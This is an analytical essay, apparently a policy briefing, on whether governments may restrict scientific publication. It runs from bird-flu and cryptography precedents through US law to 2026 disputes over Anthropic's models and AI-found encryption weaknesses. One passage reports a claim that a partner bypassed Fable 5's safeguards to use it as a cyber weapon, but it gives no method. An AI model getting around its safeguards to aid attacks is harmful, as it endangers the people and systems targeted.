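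Advocates of restriction point out that a third of the board's voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and that the board wanted a way to give sensitive details to people who needed them. The lack of one was an administrative problem that has since been solved in at least one case, where a non-profit now vets applicants for the data behind the DNA-screening paper. The 2012 failure is therefore a good reason to set up a custodian before asking a journal to withhold anything, but it is weak evidence that managed access can never work.

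Both sides can agree that the board intervened too late. Fouchier had already described his results in public, and Holtcamp notes that a finished manuscript is almost impossible to contain. American policy therefore moved towards reviewing proposals before the government funds them. The 2013 rules for H5N1 set seven conditions, including that the altered virus could plausibly arise in nature and that no safer experiment would answer the question. These reviews need not slow science much. When researchers screened 3,444 annual progress reports from government-funded projects, they flagged only 2.9% as possibly open to misuse.

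Epstein stresses that even the 2024 version of the policy covers only government-funded research. The same approach would miss most frontier AI research, because companies fund it themselves.

### The attempt to control academic cryptography

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would present cryptography papers. Meyer warned that publishing such work might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency was behind the letter and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

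Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but could not go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the graduate students speak, so two of them stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two secrecy orders that the US government issued against inventors under the Invention Secrecy Act. One threatened George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, with two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of an encryption device. It gave no reasons, no end date and no information about how to appeal. The other stopped three engineers in Seattle from selling an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public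 outcry, and the government withdrew them in 1978.

By then the knowledge was spreading quickly. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had devised RSA, an encryption method that became the basis of much internet security, and received 7,000 requests for their technical report. An NSA panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law or persuade researchers to cooperate. He first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but an internal NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", since Congress and the Carter administration both wanted looser controls.

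Inman then turned to persuasion. A committee of academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer considered compulsory review of cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because it could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed instead that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain its objections as far as it could, an author could appeal to a panel of five, and nobody had to obey the result. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

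By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and settled both cases with the authors. It still worried that someone would publish a "blockbuster" result without warning. The system weakened, so Davida's fear did not come true. Inman told Stanford Magazine that the system "fell apart" after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

The government kept more control over encryption products than over papers. In the 1970s the NSA pressed IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks used widely, from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so removing eight made the cipher 256 times easier to break by brute force. Export controls also slowed the spread of strong encryption for years, abroad and in the United States.

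Defenders of open publication have a strong case here. The research that the NSA wanted to limit now protects ordinary commerce, and Inman says that if he had the decision again, he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could become available. His change of mind is good evidence that officials can see a real danger and still badly underestimate how much publication helps people who protect systems. The danger also arrived more slowly than he had feared, but mainly because few people outside governments bought encryption at first, so the delay was as much luck as proof that the fear was foolish.

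Supporters of some restraint can reply that the voluntary system hindered researchers very little, since the NSA objected to only two of 46 papers. But Wallerstein warned against copying it too freely. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and an expert agency that could judge them. Frontier AI has many thousands of researchers, and no agency could judge all their work as well as the NSA could judge a cipher. The voluntary system therefore suits AI discoveries in codebreaking, such as those of late 2026, better than AI research in general.

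Hellman still thinks he would have done most of what he did, but he told Stanford Magazine that at the time he had listened to his ego instead of asking what was right. His account is a warning to release committees because scientists who have made a breakthrough want people to know about it. They should not be the only judges of whether publishing it is safe. Officials whose job is eavesdropping are also biased, but against publication.

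### What American law protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can do to speakers, but it does not stop a journal from rejecting a paper or a company from withholding one. To forbid publication in advance, which lawyers call **prior restraint**, the government must overcome a very strong presumption that the ban is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome that presumption.

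The main exception came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication. He made essentially the argument for acting before a danger is proven, reasoning that wrongly blocking the article would harm the magazine's freedom, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

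The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. The case shows that an American judge may accept severity and irreversibility as grounds for censorship, and that independent rediscovery can easily defeat such an order. It is a weak precedent for restricting AI papers because no appeals court reviewed the reasoning and the government relied on a statute about nuclear secrets that has no equivalent for AI.

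Computer code raised a harder question because it both expresses ideas and does things. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision when it agreed to rehear the case, though people often quote it as settled law. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question.

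The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The Second Circuit agreed in 2001 but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A model's weights are further from ordinary speech than source code, since no person can read them to learn an idea. A limit on releasing weights would therefore probably be easier to defend than a limit on publishing the paper that describes how to train them. The First Amendment would apply in full to a ban on publishing methods, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Joining a treaty would not change this, because a treaty cannot override Americans' constitutional rights.

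Federal policy protects university research as well. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) reports that a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review found that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American security. Three years after that review, President Reagan issued NSDD-189, which says that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, agencies should formally classify the work rather than impose vaguer limits. The directive gives universities a strong argument against informal pressure, but it allows exceptions that Congress has written into law, it was not written for privately funded research, and a later president can withdraw it.

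American export rules contain a similar protection. The Commerce Department generally does not require a licence for unclassified technology that is already public, or for fundamental research that its authors intend to publish. These rules protect many papers before publication, whereas the Dutch court required Fouchier to prove that his work was basic research. The exemption also leaves the department little basis for requiring an export licence for an AI model once its developer has published the weights, though, oddly, it can try to control a model that never leaves the developer's servers.

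### The June 2026 limits on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department made such an attempt on 12 June 2026, with the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred access by foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

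*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the former White House adviser David Sacks claimed a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If Anthropic was right, the order could have done little to reduce the danger. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on rivals with comparable hacking skills, which makes the order hard to justify even on the government's account.

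The June order's legal basis was plausible but weak. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department has used them fairly regularly to control exports of computer chips to China, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein describes the June order as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

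Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied its order to every foreign national. It also cited its power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

Even if the department has the authority to control the models, it has to show that letting someone use one is an export. Under its rules, a company exports technology if it "releases" that technology to a foreigner, even within the United States. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Under its rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export either, although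 a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from the program.

The government's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on many of Fable's answers and so acquire some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules disregard a similar possibility, that someone could recover source code from a finished program. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology. That might justify blocking certain answers, but it could justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters did not work. He also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

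Anthropic might have argued that its models fell under the exemption for widely available software. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, but it seems hard to win, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use the service could not copy the model.

The full restriction lasted two weeks, and the remaining limits lasted four more days. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June the department let listed American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls on both models but kept the power to reimpose them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and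 report malicious activity. A company had sued on 23 June to challenge the order, arguing partly that the model and its answers are legally protected information.

LeCun thought the order was wrong in principle but expected it to have little effect in the end. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. That is too strong as a general rule, because Anthropic cut off access within hours. A company that runs its own model can control who uses it, which is the advantage Amodei claims for closed models over open ones. Some European legislators worried about that power, calling it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own systems.

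Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair and transparent process set out in law, but did not dispute that governments should be able to block dangerous models. It also warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new model, since no company can prevent every attempt to get around its safeguards. Rozenshtein similarly thinks that if Congress wants this power to exist, it should write standards for it. Their objection applies even more strongly to secret orders against papers, because the June order left scientists free to publish anything they knew about the models.

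### European law and its research exemptions

Under the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research must be free of constraint, though governments may limit that freedom by law if the limit is proportionate and serves a legitimate purpose. The EU's AI Act respects that freedom mostly by exempting AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market.

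These exemptions have limits that matter to a company laboratory. A model loses the first exemption if its developer also sells it, and the second does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act should seldom affect a university group that trains a model, studies it and publishes a paper, but the group may have duties if it offers the model to the public.

The Act also treats some open models more leniently. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence is exempt from most of these requirements, but must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then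 assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

The European Commission's guidelines also define "open" narrowly. A licence that allows only research, or that requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, does not qualify, so some models commonly called open do not get the lighter treatment. None of these duties forbids publishing weights, but the developer of a very capable model may struggle to show that it has controlled the risks after strangers have downloaded the weights.

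### California and New York

Many researchers opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 because of the same difficulty. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have required their developers to test for catastrophic dangers, take reasonable care to prevent them, and be able to shut a model down completely. No university could afford to train such a model, so the bill would have regulated little academic work directly.

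Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill because she thought companies would stop releasing open models if they might be liable for what other people did with them, and universities would then lose models they depend on. LeCun and Ng also opposed the bill, while Bengio and Hinton supported it. Later amendments addressed part of the objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control and making people who substantially retrained a model responsible for the result. The rest of the objection was a reasonable but untested forecast of how companies would react to legal risk.

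Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment under the law.

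New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it exempted universities' academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The agreed version requires safety plans and quick incident reports, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

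A scientist in California or New York can still describe a new training method, criticise a company's safety claims or report a dangerous capability without either state's permission. If anything, the two states' laws increase what the public can read, because they make companies publish safety plans they might otherwise keep private. Companies may object to being compelled to publish, which is a different objection from censorship.

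Most recent AI safety laws thus regulate what developers do with their models, so an argument for free scientific publication does not count against them. Critics can still object that such laws are expensive, badly drafted or likely to discourage open releases. Most of the laws that can stop a scientist from publishing, such as the Invention Secrecy Act and the export rules applied to Fouchier, long predate proposals to regulate superintelligence.

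## A worked case: AI research on codebreaking in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the US government apparently asked three AI companies to stop a line of codebreaking research that had already produced results. This goes further than asking them to keep the results secret. Much of the story comes from anonymous sources, so a committee has to separate on-the-record statements from anonymous claims before it judges the case.

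### Two sets of discoveries

Websites mostly protect their traffic with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer method that needs shorter keys. A large quantum computer could break both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, has therefore adopted replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

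On 30 November, Anthropic published papers reporting results its AI had found about lattices, including a new quantum attack on some lattices with a special structure. Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, judged that the attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) adds that the papers did not improve any attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice methods. A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack breaks neither standard, but it expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

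The other discoveries are secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption that secures internet traffic (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported the flaws to the government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used encryption.

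The public had learned of these discoveries three days earlier, on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026), the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice within hours, and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed. Edoardo Persichetti, who studies mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

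None of these statements names the weak algorithms, but Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known encryption library, worked backwards from that guidance in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026) reports in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then backed off and told people to follow the NSA's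 guidelines.

### The reported pause

On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The fullest account is Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which relies on two anonymous people. They said that Google's work had stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. They also described rules the NSA had proposed to the companies. People in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would see any significant codebreaking result first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

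On the same day, VandeHei (2026) also reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Several news organisations have now published versions of the story, which makes it more credible, though they may all have spoken to the same few people.

The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). An agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe it was not slowing technology down, so this statement does not rule out such a request. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether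 it had asked companies to pause or narrow the research.

| Claim | Who has said so openly | Standing on 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Anthropic, OpenAI, American and British agencies | Confirmed |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods | Both companies | Confirmed |
| The weaknesses are in 256-bit elliptic curves | No official or AI company | Inference and hearsay |
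| Three companies paused research at the NSA's request | Neither the companies nor the NSA | Anonymous reports, without a clear denial |
| The NSA has proposed clearances and a first look | Neither the companies nor the NSA | Anonymous reports about proposals |

Retellings have also made the reported plans sound more definite and more restrictive. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive that would cut off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research. Reuters' sources described proposals to limit what customers could do with the tools. A committee that starts from the stronger version may debate a rule that nobody has written.

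### Papers, findings or the work itself

The only certain fact is that Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods. The chemists who published their warning about toxic molecules without the list made a similar decision, but the two companies have withheld much more. Nobody outside a small circle can say which encryption method is weak, or how weak it is.

Pausing the research would be much more severe, because it would prevent people from learning things, including things defenders need. Anthropic's pause apparently did not cover everything, since the company published the lattice papers while its work was reportedly on hold. It may have finished the papers earlier, or the pause may have covered only attacks on encryption already in use.

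The effect of giving the NSA a first look at findings depends on what it could do next. If it could only read a finding, the author would lose some privacy and perhaps a few days. If it could also delay or forbid publication, the rule would amount to compulsory review. A clearance requirement would restrict people as well as findings. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers worried that officials might classify the cryptographers' work and then bar them from reading it.

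It also matters whether the companies could have refused. In June the same administration had ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two models, and the company had to switch both off. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all commercial models under a voluntary testing programme, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A company in that position may find it hard to treat a request as optional, so critics can fairly raise some of their objections to compulsion here, even if there was no order.

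### Whether the risk is speculative

Researchers at two companies have found the weaknesses, so nobody has to forecast whether they exist. That makes the danger less speculative than most in this debate, but outsiders still have to take somebody's word for it. A legislator should distinguish a danger nobody has observed from one whose evidence is being withheld, because the remedy for withheld evidence is to let an independent person examine it.

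There are decent reasons to believe the companies. They say they found the weaknesses separately, and two governments have backed them up. Both companies had also planned to replace their own encryption several years from now and are now aiming for the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just for show. An AI company gains from seeming to have a powerful model, but that motive doesn't explain why the British government agreed.

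The size of the danger is much less certain. Schneier pointed out that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call a cipher broken when somebody finds any attack clearly faster than the designers intended. The best publicly known attack by ordinary computers on a good 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that took 2¹¹⁰ steps would be about 260,000 times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need some 41 million years. If the new attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks. Both would count as breaks, and the public record doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

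According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The people making this forecast have seen the evidence and can test it, but it isn't clearly a forecast of catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, expects that if China cracked encryption first, it would quietly use the advantage for spying and would almost certainly not "melt the internet". If so, the loss could be very large without approaching the collapse of essential systems, and an extinction-sized figure would not belong in the break-even formula for this case.

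### What publication would add

The added risk of publishing the methods depends on how soon somebody hostile would find them anyway. Mowshowitz guesses about 12 months for Chinese developers. Nic Carter, whom he quotes, guesses six to nine, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. The 90-day figure refers to general ability, which may be a poor guide to ability in one branch of mathematics.

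Suppose the companies found the weaknesses four months ago and rivals are 12 months behind. Publishing today would give attackers eight extra months. If the companies kept the weaknesses secret, a bank that needs six months to replace its encryption could finish before rivals found them. If rivals are only six months behind, secrecy would protect the bank for just two of those six months. The companies have deliberately withheld their discovery dates, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

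Rivals already know that AI has found new weaknesses in the mathematics, and the NSA's guidance was specific enough for Valsorda to guess, the day it appeared, where they might be. Naming the affected algorithm would therefore reveal less to a competent rival than publishing the method would, and it would help defenders a good deal. This makes the case for withholding the name weaker than the case for withholding the method, unless Valsorda guessed wrong and officials want rivals to be misled.

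Delay also protects some things better than others. Spies already record encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA warned. If they have copied a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for ten years, keeping the attack secret for one year leaves the cable exposed for the other nine. Only a quick upgrade limits that harm, by reducing how much traffic spies can collect now and decrypt later. Delay works better against forged digital signatures. An attacker who wants to pass off malicious software as a genuine update has to do it while computers still trust the old signatures, so a year's delay could prevent the attack entirely if everyone replaced them in time.

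### What silence costs

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, makes the most detailed complaint about the secrecy. He observes that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice papers and does not name any vulnerable algorithm. People have filled the gap with rumours. He fears a rushed replacement of encryption everywhere, like the Y2K repairs but without the years of planning and testing. This would cost more than a planned move and could take down important systems.

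An invented example shows how the missing name might delay urgent repairs. A company has 1,000 systems that use old encryption, of which 300 use the weak method, and it can replace 50 a month. If it knows which method is weak, it can fix all 300 in six months. If it doesn't know and replaces systems in random order, about 210 weak ones will remain after six months, and it will need nearly 20 months to be sure of replacing them all. The company will spend about the same in total either way, because quantum computers are a reason to replace all 1,000 eventually, but without the name it can't replace the urgent ones first.

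Large firms can cope with vague advice better than small ones. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expects cloud companies to upgrade many small businesses automatically. But in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, he expects small firms that keep critical data on their own networks to struggle. He also thinks people read far more alarm into the warnings than the officials expressed. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the upgrade a strategic priority, not an emergency. Segal and Joyce may be right, but, as Soghoian argues, a hospital's technical staff have no way to check.

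There is little evidence of harm so far. The price of bitcoin fell sharply after the announcement because bitcoin depends on cryptography. Google and Mozilla sped up their upgrades, as the officials wanted. Nobody has counted failed upgrades or wasted work.

### Whether a pause by three companies would hold

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Mowshowitz replies that governments have regulated some mathematics for decades and can largely suppress this kind. They disagree less than it seems, because Mowshowitz expects stopping the top three companies to gain only "between a few months and a year or two". Soghoian is right that the pause cannot last, but it can be useful even if it is short, as Mowshowitz argues.

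Theft is the most worrying way for it to fail. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and the NSA says foreign spies are targeting the companies' technology and people. A pause helps because spies can't steal an attack that nobody has built. But Mowshowitz points out that companies have put very little effort into breaking encryption compared with building the models. A thief who took the weights could use the model on the same problem. The pause therefore protects the researchers' notes but not the weights, which are the more valuable target. Anyone who supports a pause because of theft should want better security for the weights at least as much.

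He also says that if the pause continues while the models improve, each new model will make encryption easier to break, but nobody at the leading companies will be checking what has become breakable. When research resumes, or somebody less careful starts it, several encryption methods could be broken in quick succession. He thinks that after about six months, people would have to worry that a break could come at any time.

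One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. That is about two-thirds of a 90-day lead, or a sixth of Mowshowitz's 12 months. The comparison is a little misleading because Anthropic kept developing its models during the pause, so it lost two months of knowledge about flaws but not two months of its lead in ability.

It is also uncertain what legal authority the NSA has to impose restrictions, according to Democracy Now!, and Reuters noted that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. In the late 1970s the NSA sought a law giving it power over academic cryptography, but failed to get one and settled for voluntary review. Companies may agree to a pause without a law, but a rule binding researchers who never agreed would probably face a serious constitutional challenge.

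### Withholding results and stopping research

Goldwasser thinks responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and defenders need time, but she objects to slowing discovery. She argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in public confidence in cryptography, though cryptographers without a company commonly make the same argument. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts also believe controls on the research would damage national security.

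The two companies cited Goldwasser approvingly on 5 December, while reportedly observing the kind of pause she opposes. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". These views are compatible, since a company can think a decision is mistaken and still think the government has the right to make it. But a legislator who calls OpenAI as a witness should ask which view it would defend.

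Goldwasser's distinction seems the right starting point. A delay is most useful in a case like this, where withholding the methods for some months does fairly little harm to science and defenders have a definite use for the time. Stopping the research does much more harm, because it deprives defenders of early warning about the next weakness, and it removes little of the danger if foreign laboratories carry on.

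The best argument for a pause is that once researchers turn a weakness into a working attack, a single theft from a company's computers could expose everyone who has not upgraded. That would justify stopping work on finished attacks against methods still in wide use, while letting researchers look for new weaknesses under tight security. The line between the two would be hard to draw. Altman observed that people who design new ciphers have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks can often be used against older ciphers. But this difficulty is a reason to supervise the work carefully, and hardly a reason to stop both kinds. Mowshowitz would accept the whole pause if the consequences of a break were bad enough. That condition is fair, but only people with access can assess whether it is met.

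### Questions for a closed hearing

The public record is enough to establish that the weaknesses exist, that a fix is available, and that a pause by three companies is at best temporary. It leaves open how serious the weaknesses are, how much publication would add, and whether the companies were free to refuse. A legislator with a security clearance could reduce the uncertainty about most of these questions in an afternoon.

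| Question | Who could answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How many steps does the best attack take? | The two companies | If it is far out of reach, there is less need for either secrecy or haste |
| When did the companies find the weaknesses? | The two companies | The date shows how much of their lead is left |
| Did the NSA already know? | The NSA | If it did, other governments may know too |
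| Could a company have refused to pause? | The companies and the NSA | A request backed by a threat needs a legal basis |
| What would end the pause? | The NSA | A pause with no end condition is a ban |

Soghoian thinks everything else depends on whether the NSA already knew. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a first look would let it know about a flaw before its targets did. That is a conflict of interest even if every official behaves well. Soghoian would rather have independent cryptographers briefed and free to speak, and have NIST speak for the government. The briefing could begin before the methods are safe to publish, as long as the cryptographers may say publicly whether the officials' description is honest.

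### Why forecasts of superintelligence are different

The episode has encouraged some people who want to restrain AI generally. Nate Soares of MIRI said, "So it turns out that we can regulate math." Others wondered why clearances should apply only to cryptography and not to all research that makes AI more capable.

The comparison shows that officials will act quickly against AI research once they believe in a danger, but it does little to show that they should do so over superintelligence. In the codebreaking case, somebody has found the flaw, a replacement exists, and the operators who have to install it are known, so the secrecy can end when enough of them have finished. The companies could then publish their methods, and any competent mathematician could check whether the warning was justified. For superintelligence, nobody can yet name an equivalent of ML-KEM, or a date after which it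 would be safe to publish the research that MIRI's treaty would forbid.

Critics therefore cannot dismiss the codebreaking danger as conjecture, and their stronger objections here are about cost, secrecy and power. Even Mowshowitz, who favours slowing AI, sees in the cryptography pause "the same problems with trying to slow down AI progress in general, in microcosm". If three cooperative companies and a capable agency can hold back one narrow field for a year or two at most, holding back all AI research for decades would require far stronger controls, and far better evidence to justify them.
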